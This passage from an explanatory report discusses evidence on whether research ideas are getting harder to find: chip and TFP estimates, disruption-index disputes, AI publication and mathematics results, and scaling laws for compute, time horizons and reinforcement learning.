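Guzey and colleagues examined what assumptions would overturn the 18-fold figure for chips. They start from the 8-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues get by weighting for patents. They halve it by supposing that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes, such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people left for software, and that this cuts the number of ideas per person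 fourfold. Together, these adjustments leave effort flat. If aging, bureaucratic companies also made each researcher half as effective, chip ideas would have become twice as easy to find.

Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They offer the exercise to show how many unmeasured factors the headline figure leaves out. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005. Clancy similarly points out that the share of research aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent to explain the whole change.

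The talent argument exposes a gap in the work of Bloom and colleagues, who assume that pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom's team offers no evidence for this and that pay scales vary less than talent does. But the reason for the extra cost matters less when estimating what it costs to keep a trend going. If an industry needs four times as many researchers because its best people have left, it still has to pay the larger workforce.

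These corrections reduce the estimate of how much harder chip ideas became to find, and they also raise the estimated return to chip research. If effort on chip density rose only 4-fold, it doubled twice while density doubled more than 21 times, so the return was nearly 11 instead of 5.

The blog Nintil reworked the same spending data and came to a similar view of the main result. One worry was that Intel, by far the biggest spender, had simply become inefficient. Intel increased its research budget 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its budget only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a standard speed test, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. But AMD started far behind, and it pays another company, TSMC, to manufacture its chips.

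Nintil therefore set the chip designers aside and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work most directly concerns fitting more transistors into less space. Their spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after dividing by wages and at least 8-fold after adjusting for consumer prices instead. If density kept doubling every two years, the return over this period was a little over 3. Nintil found no plausible way to analyze the data that gives constant research productivity. It took this as a reason to doubt the model more than to doubt whether science is healthy, because constant effort may never have produced constant percentage growth.

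### Disputes over the outputs

Transistor density makes progress in chips look faster than any other measure does. Nintil notes that other measures, such as the speed of a single processor core, have slowed while density has kept growing at the same rate. The same research effort would show a lower return on those measures, so the figure of 5 applies to density, not to computing in general.

TFP has worse problems. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Because TFP can fall for decades while technology improves, it is a poor basis for a precise β, and the economy-wide value of 3.4 deserves much less confidence than the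 0.2 for chips.

Guzey and colleagues also show that crop yields and TFP have grown by roughly constant amounts, rather than constant percentages, since the mid-twentieth century. Bloom and colleagues answer that this strengthens their conclusion, because if exponentially growing research produces only linear progress, exponential progress is even harder to sustain.

A newer line of work accepts that growth per researcher has fallen but denies that this is because ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to Census Bureau records of all private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. They then looked separately at how many patents firms got from their research and how much growth followed from those patents.

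Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Within a firm, a 1 percent increase in research spending went with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more at the end. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not explain fell, especially after 2002. Patents per research dollar did fall among listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, but these companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent.

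Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article based on an earlier version of this research, blames markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have been taking market share from more productive ones and that investors now value the average patent less. A better seed doesn't raise average yields if farmers don't buy it. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing, also finds that the return on research spending rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that research results must be going out of date faster as firms compete to overtake each other, which would explain why each firm could gain more from research while overall economic growth did not speed up.

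How far the patent evidence contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends on how much each patent contributes to growth. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, patents per unit of effort directly measure research productivity, which has therefore risen. If each patent adds one unit to a growing stock of ideas, the law of motion predicts that patents per unit of effort will rise whenever β is below 1, even though the same effort produces less percentage growth. The growth estimates of Fort and colleagues fit the second reading better, because they relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. On that reading, a firm needs more and more patents to keep growing at the same rate. Fort and colleagues also caution that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may matter more for growth.

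The argument about markets applies mainly to the cases that measure economic results, such as TFP, company sales and, to a lesser extent, crop yields on working farms. It barely affects the chip case, because chip density is an engineering measurement and does not fall when the wrong company has the larger market share. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the argument to AI and concludes that a vast supply of artificial researchers would do less for economic growth if a shortage of ideas is not what limits it. Whether those researchers could keep improving AI itself is a separate question.

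### What carries over to AI

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy summarizes, is a small case study of machine learning. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of people publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold without improvement visibly speeding up, and the results for language processing were similar. This is the same pattern as in chips, though a count of authors leaves out the growth in the compute they used.

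Beyond that pattern, the older industries provide no standard value of β to apply to AI. The estimates run from −0.9 for cotton to 7.2 for corn, and two ways of counting the research on one crop can give estimates further apart than those for chips and listed firms. Moore's law became famous because it lasted, which makes chip density a risky analogy for algorithmic efficiency, even though both are technical measurements of something that improves very quickly. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist a century or two earlier would have had to study mechanical gears or electrical relays, and would have learned nothing about the transistors that later replaced them. A study of a single component can't measure how often such replacements arrive.

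Short records can also mislead. Someone who studied cancer research in 1985, with ten years of data, would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find. The GPT-2 gauge of algorithmic efficiency covers only seven years.

The return of 5 for chips also cannot be compared directly with a return for AI, because effort is usually measured differently in the two cases. Bloom and colleagues measure equipment by its cost relative to wages, while Cunningham and colleagues count the calculations that AI companies run. If an AI company's research budget doubles in a year relative to wages, its experimental compute triples because chips got cheaper, and algorithmic efficiency also triples, then the return is about 1.6 when effort is measured by budget and 1 when it is measured by compute. Chip designers' computers also improved enormously between 1971 and 2014. An effort measure that included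 this improvement would have risen far more than 18-fold and given a return below 5.

When research effort stops growing in a field that has been on a steady exponential trend, the time until the field's growth rate halves depends only on λ and on how fast effort had been growing. It can therefore be calculated without a borrowed estimate of β. With λ = 1, the growth rate would halve in about 15 years for chips, where effort grew by 6.8 percent a year. If AI research effort has been tripling every year, the growth rate would halve in 11 months, or in 22 months if λ is 0.5.

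## Evidence from papers, patents and mathematical problems

Most fields of science have no output as easy to measure as transistor density or crop yields. Researchers studying whether discoveries in these fields are getting harder often use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, to look for indirect signs. Papers might cite more sources and have more authors if new work requires more background knowledge, and they might displace older papers less often if major discoveries are becoming rarer.

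All of these signs can have other causes. Reference lists also grow when journals expect more thorough citation, and author lists grow when laboratories credit people they used to leave out. Databases often lack the reference lists of older papers, so an apparent change in science can be the result of better record-keeping.

### The disruption index

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, tests whether people who cite a paper still cite the work it was based on. If they stop, the paper has probably made the older work less relevant. The study applies this test to 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010.

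Their measure, the CD index, starts from all the later papers that cite either the paper in question or one of its references within five years. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and P is the number that cite only the references, its predecessors. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + P)

The index runs from −1, where a paper consolidates earlier work, to 1, where it disrupts it. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its references or both. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The index is the first count minus the second, divided by the total, or (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced a rival model, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because it built on theorems that later researchers kept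 citing. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a small advance.

Between 1945 and 2010 the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell by more than 78 percent in every category between 1980 and 2010, although the article's text and one of its captions give different exact figures. The declines were steepest in the early years. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also became less common in titles, while verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common.

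However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total published each year rose enormously. Kortum's search model predicts a similar pattern, in which exponentially growing effort finds new records at a steady rate. If these works drive progress, and each one advances knowledge by a similar percentage, their constant number is better evidence of a positive β than the fall in average disruptiveness. The average would also fall if scientists published more minor papers alongside the same major ones.

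Park and colleagues doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains the decline, because different fields seem unlikely to use theirs up at similar rates. They instead link the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier knowledge. But a change in citation habits or data quality that affected every field would also produce similar declines.

### The dispute over missing references

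Missing data can badly distort the index. In the example above, suppose the database is missing the paper's two references. The two later papers that cited both now count as citing only the paper, and the two that cited only a reference are no longer counted. The index becomes 8/8, or 1. Any paper with at least one citation and no recorded references gets this maximum score. If older records are more likely to lack references, the average index will fall as record-keeping improves.

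Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the measured decline to errors in the data. A fault in plotting software had removed the highest scores from the histograms in the original article, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. When the team excluded these, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

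The papers in that check came from SciSciNet, an open database, while the original study had used Web of Science, which requires a license. In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk looked up the same 100 papers in Web of Science, which contained 48 of them and had recorded the references correctly for 45. They also found that the SciSciNet sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. The share of the sample that wasn't research, such as editorials and reviews, fell from 40 percent to 8 percent between 1945 and 2010, which could itself explain why entries without references became rarer.

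Even without those entries, average disruptiveness in the SciSciNet data falls by 15.5 percentile points. In Web of Science, the decline also remains after the statistical adjustment that Holst and colleagues proposed. Park and colleagues estimate the adjusted fall at 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, and note that the fall for papers is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

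The adjusted decline is much smaller than the original falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The adjustment also allows for other changes in citation practice, so missing references may not explain the whole difference. With more than 20 million papers, almost any decline would be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance. A real decline probably remains, but the original drop of more than 90 percent is a poor guide to how much harder research has become.

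According to Park and colleagues, nearly 100 other studies have found declining disruptiveness, including some that don't use citations. Several studies have found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. But AI research could be getting both more disruptive and more difficult, because the index measures whether new work displaces old work, not how much effort the new work took.

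### Crowded fields

A field might also slow down because too many people are publishing in it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two ways this could happen. Readers with too many papers to read may rely on famous work to make sense of new ideas, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. So many new ideas may also compete for attention that none gradually gains a following.

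Chu and Evans tested this with 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers correlates at only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers tend to stay on top. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

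The next table gives their estimates of how disruptiveness changes with field size. "Highly disruptive" means in the top 5 percent on a disruption measure closely related to the CD index. The last column is the share of such papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Share with a positive disruption score | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers per year |
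|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes 100 times as many papers therefore produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers measured research effort and highly disruptive papers measured progress, λ would be about 0.4 overall, and only about 0.2 between the two larger field sizes. Neither measure is very good, but the comparison helps to show that the theory concerns λ. Crowding lowers λ because it depends on how much work people do at the same time. Unlike a field that had used up its easy discoveries, a crowded field could recover if it published less.

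Large fields also tend to be older, and a mature field may settle on a few central papers for good reasons. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Veteran scholars cite famous papers more often as their own fields grow. This gives Chu and Evans's explanation some support, because a new generation with different habits can't account for the change.

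Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in their data. However, AI companies can test a training method by measuring how well the resulting model performs, so a good method depends less on getting readers' attention. AI systems could also read far more of the new literature than any person can.

### References, authors and benchmarks in AI

Studies of AI publications have mostly looked for a growing burden of knowledge. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, used the publication database Semantic Scholar to collect 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, along with 1,422 prominent preprints. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and rose more among the preprints. Harrison took this as a sign that new work in AI requires more background knowledge.

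A commenter on the post thought academic culture was a better explanation, because graduate students now face pressure to publish more papers and can do so by joining each other's projects. The commenter also suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of AI researchers, which would make ideas seem *easier* to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording had been too strong, but pointed out that academic culture can't explain why teams of inventors on patents have grown too.

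The commenter makes a good objection, and there are other reasons for caution. Earlier studies of mathematics and economics looked only at researchers' first publications. Harrison did not, so part of the increase could come from a growing share of senior researchers, who may have more collaborators. Large training runs also need many engineers, which would lengthen author lists even if each person needed to know no more than before.

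Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, provides more direct evidence than longer reference lists, because it found that benchmark progress did not speed up as more people published. But benchmark scores can also mislead, because when models already answer 95 percent of a test correctly, even an excellent new idea can raise the score by at most five percentage points. The thesis also describes the field before large language models came to dominate it.

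### Mathematics in 2026

Researchers can be compared on the same task in mathematics, because an open problem doesn't change while people work on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing a set of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

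The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. It therefore made progress on about 9 percent of the original list and fully solved about 6 percent. For 42 percent of the 372, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. Tim Santens wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts, that the result had seemed like "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’,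 ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with the view that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honors in mathematics.

These problems were hard for people. Jake Boggan had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem in graph theory, before finding it solved in the release. Boggan compared the news to hearing of a former girlfriend's sudden death, in a reaction that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. After a smaller release in August, Yuen (2026) described in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* seeing the model get a result on a topic Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

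Difficulty therefore depends on who is doing the research. Open problems are those that human mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so few of them suit human strengths. A researcher with different strengths may find some of them easy. Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts suggests that breadth of knowledge was one of the model's strengths. Sauer had developed a trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another and used it in a paper on curvature. The model applied the trick to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Similarly, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

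A field that looks exhausted can thus start producing results again when a new kind of researcher arrives. In the law of motion, such a researcher acts like a sudden increase in research effort. Progress speeds up, but if β is positive, it slows again unless the researchers keep improving or growing in number. How quickly it slows depends on the problems the model did not solve.

The October results give little information about those. Suppose each of the 4,000 problems had the same 9.3 percent chance of being solved in one attempt. A second attempt at the remaining 3,628 would then produce about 337 more results. If instead the 372 solved problems were the only ones that suited this model, a second attempt might produce almost none. A single pass gives the same count in both cases. Estimating how fast difficulty rises would require knowing which problems the model failed to solve and how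 the results grew with repeated or longer attempts. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

The cost is uncertain for the same reason. Each result took an average of about three hours of computation on the scale of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost of this at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole run cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is still cheap compared with years of a mathematician's salary, but it excludes the cost of developing the model. It may also exclude the most expensive work, since the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure.

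Failures could matter even more for the August release, which covered ten long-open problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison read this as the price per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that the number was about 500. If that is right and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about 50 times as much as the published figure implies.

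Solving open problems also does not necessarily advance technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them.

Mathematics may be an unusually favorable field for AI researchers, because they can work on a proof without running physical experiments and a computer can check the result. Testing a new method for training AI models usually still requires an expensive experiment.

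## Experiments on how much capability extra compute buys

An AI company can also raise capability without new ideas, by training a larger model on more data with its existing methods. Researchers study this by holding algorithmic efficiency fixed and varying only compute. In most of their results, equal gains in capability require multiplying compute by a similar factor.

### The scaling law for prediction error

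Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. The less probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. In many experiments, loss has closely followed this formula:

L = E + P·N^(−a) + Q·D^(−b)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, P, Q, a and b from training runs.

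Training takes about 6·N·D calculations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade model size against data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out what follows from the best trade-off. The best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms above the floor then shrink at the same rate, which leaves a scaling law in compute alone:

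L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = ab/(a+b)

Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a target loss:

C = (K / (L − E))^(1/κ)

Suppose the floor is 1.7, κ is 0.15 and a company's current model has a loss of 2.1. The table shows how much compute further reductions would take.

| Target loss | Gap above the floor | Total compute, relative to the current model | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
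| 2.1 | 0.4 | 1 | – |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.8-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 15-fold |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1.7 | 0 | no finite amount | – |

As loss approaches its floor, each further reduction of the same size takes rapidly more compute. Halving the remaining gap to the floor always multiplies the compute required by the same factor, which is about 100 here but depends heavily on κ. In Lu's own illustration, κ is 0.063 and halving the gap takes about 60,000 times the compute.

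The scaling law measures compute by the number of calculations, regardless of the resources they require. Lu argues that continued scaling therefore depends on repeatedly doubling the number of useful calculations a developer gets from each unit of energy. Suppose a company has done one year's worth of computing and keeps its energy use constant. Without efficiency gains, it would need another 99 years to reach 100 times that total. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would need about ten years, according to Lu's formula.

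### From loss to ability

Gains in ability need not shrink when gains in loss do. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that makes mistakes on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 0.5 percent it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 0.25 percent about 277. The second improvement removes half as many mistakes as the first, but both improvements double the length of task the model can complete at those odds.

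If the rate of mistakes were proportional to the gap between the loss and its floor, task length would grow in proportion to C^κ. Each doubling of task length would then require multiplying compute by the same factor, even as the loss curve flattened. But real models can correct some of their mistakes, and average loss counts trivial words as well as decisive ones, so finding the actual relationship requires experiments.

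Benchmark scores measure ability poorly near either end of their range. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that most models trained with fewer than 10^24 calculations do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the trend.

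### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assume that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. They then choose the numbers that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

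The method uses no data on compute or release dates, yet its capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This relationship is a real finding about the models, although the assumed S-curve affects the spacing of the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm and roughly 15 points per tenfold increase. They get this slope from a regression across models, which does not hold algorithms fixed. Newer leading models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope may include gains that came from algorithms.

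Ho and colleagues deal with this by comparing models of different sizes within one family, which share the same training methods and data. On their original scale, the slopes are 0.18 for Meta's first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The next table compares models within two Meta families in a similar way, using Epoch AI's ECI scores. Meta trained all the models in each of the two families on about the same amount of text, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

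| Models compared | Increase in compute | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10-fold | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8.8-fold | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | 5.8-fold | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The slope for Llama 2 matches the one Cunningham and colleagues use, while Llama 3.1 gains only about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute over its whole range. Llama 3.1's slope is lower between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones. This looks like flattening, but the data are too imprecise to be sure, because the two larger models' scores differ by only 3.5 points and the 90 percent interval around each is more than 6 points wide. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope for Llama 3.1 and trust it less than the other two.

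According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, achieving that through compute alone would require compute to grow about 8.6-fold a year. If it adds only 8 points, compute would have to grow about 56-fold. Training compute has actually grown only four- to fivefold a year, so in either case much of the gain must have come from better methods, including longer reasoning.

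### The Llama and Qwen experiment

The time horizon has more natural units than the ECI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested how it depends on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that effective compute determines the horizon. If the horizon has grown exponentially while compute grew at a steady rate, their model implies that the horizon is a power of effective compute. Among models that share the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Better algorithms should shift the line without changing its slope.

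They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, but for Llama they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a single slope to all the data but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. After accounting for the starting levels, compute explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²).

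The horizons rose less steeply for the largest models, which Whitfill and colleagues suspected was partly due to how Meta trained Llama. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on as much text as the 405-billion-parameter one, far more than was efficient for its size. Larger models therefore also used compute more efficiently, which made the first increases in compute look especially productive. To correct for this, they used the loss formula to calculate how much compute would have been needed to reach each model's loss with the best balance of size and data. With this correction, the R² rose to 0.949.

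When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope change with compute, it still declined in the best fit, which had an R² of 0.972. The extra parameter explained almost half of the variation that the straight line had not. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of a straight line, since a gently bending curve can also produce one. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the experiment decisive, because it covers only two families. They also use the relation to forecast how slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons.

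Their estimate of the slope is about 0.454, meaning that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454 percent. The increase needed to double the horizon is

2^(1/0.454) ≈ 4.6

A tenfold increase in effective compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. Going from tasks that take a person eight hours to ones that take 40 would require about 35 times the effective compute.

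The work of Ho and colleagues offers a partial check. They found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability scale (R² = 0.85). Combined with their slopes for the three Llama families, this relationship implies that doubling the horizon takes 2.8 times the compute for the first Llama, 2.6 times for Llama 2 and 4.8 times for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 figure agrees well with the estimate of 4.6, but both rely on Llama 3.1, the family with the weakest returns. Doubling the horizon could easily take closer to three times the compute.

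The 4.6-fold figure fits the older trend well. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the horizon should double about every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025. The figure fits faster progress much less well. METR saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024, and sustaining that pace would take nearly 100 times more effective compute each year. Algorithms may have improved far faster than before, or the slope from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 may not apply to reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a different kind of training.

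### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The scaling law for loss does not cover RL training. Cunningham and colleagues note that RL scaling laws remain largely unpublished.

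The largest open study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They describe the share of problems a model solves, p, with an S-shaped curve:

p(C) = p₀ + (p_max − p₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here C is RL compute, p₀ is the starting score, p_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, the model makes 90 percent of the possible gain at nine times C_mid and 99 percent at 99 times C_mid.

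In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured its progress on 1,000 problems kept out of the training data. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent of problems solved. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives. Several other common adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

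A run that has stopped improving has reached a limit only for that model, data and method. A rapid rise in the compute needed for each gain is a different problem. On a log-linear curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so scores can keep rising until they reach the test's maximum, but each gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

An S-curve and a log-linear curve are hard to tell apart before a run reaches its limit. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

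Cheng and colleagues then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only version stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The other version leveled off on several tests and in its average score, as the S-curve predicted. They also prove, under simplified assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit in that range is therefore weak evidence about whether scores will eventually level off. They note that Meta has reported log-linear gains for Muse Spark, one of its leading models, but those were gains in scores during training.

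The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. Companies want RL to improve general ability, so a smooth curve on the subject a model was trained on may overstate how much the extra compute helps.

RL can also improve reliability without widening the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that after RL a model solved more problems on its first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent.

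### The cost of longer reasoning

A developer can also use more compute each time someone runs a model, by letting it reason for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared this with using more compute for RL, based on charts that OpenAI released for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The slope for RL was half as steep, so Ord concluded that a rise from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later OpenAI chart was consistent with this: scores rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

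Ord argues that companies could scale up RL with little added compute only because they started with so little of it. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as the initial training on text, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further one multiplies it by almost ten. By Ord's estimate, matching the improvement between successive GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more RL compute. Starting from the point where the two stages were equal, this would take as much electricity as the world produces in five years, which makes such a run impossible even if RL could keep improving models indefinitely.

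A tenfold increase in compute improves a model more when it is used for longer reasoning than for a larger training run. However, the company pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, while it pays for the training run only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions both parts of this argument. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had only a few data points for estimating the slopes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, their best method improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older standard method, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's training.

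The cost of using a model at a fixed level of ability also falls quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

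Falling costs make existing abilities affordable, but a capability trendline tracks the best models, which have to keep gaining new abilities. If a new ability needs 100 times more reasoning than customers will pay for, a five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost would make it affordable in two to three years. Computing capacity is growing too. In a November 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity for running agents would grow 100-fold in about three years.

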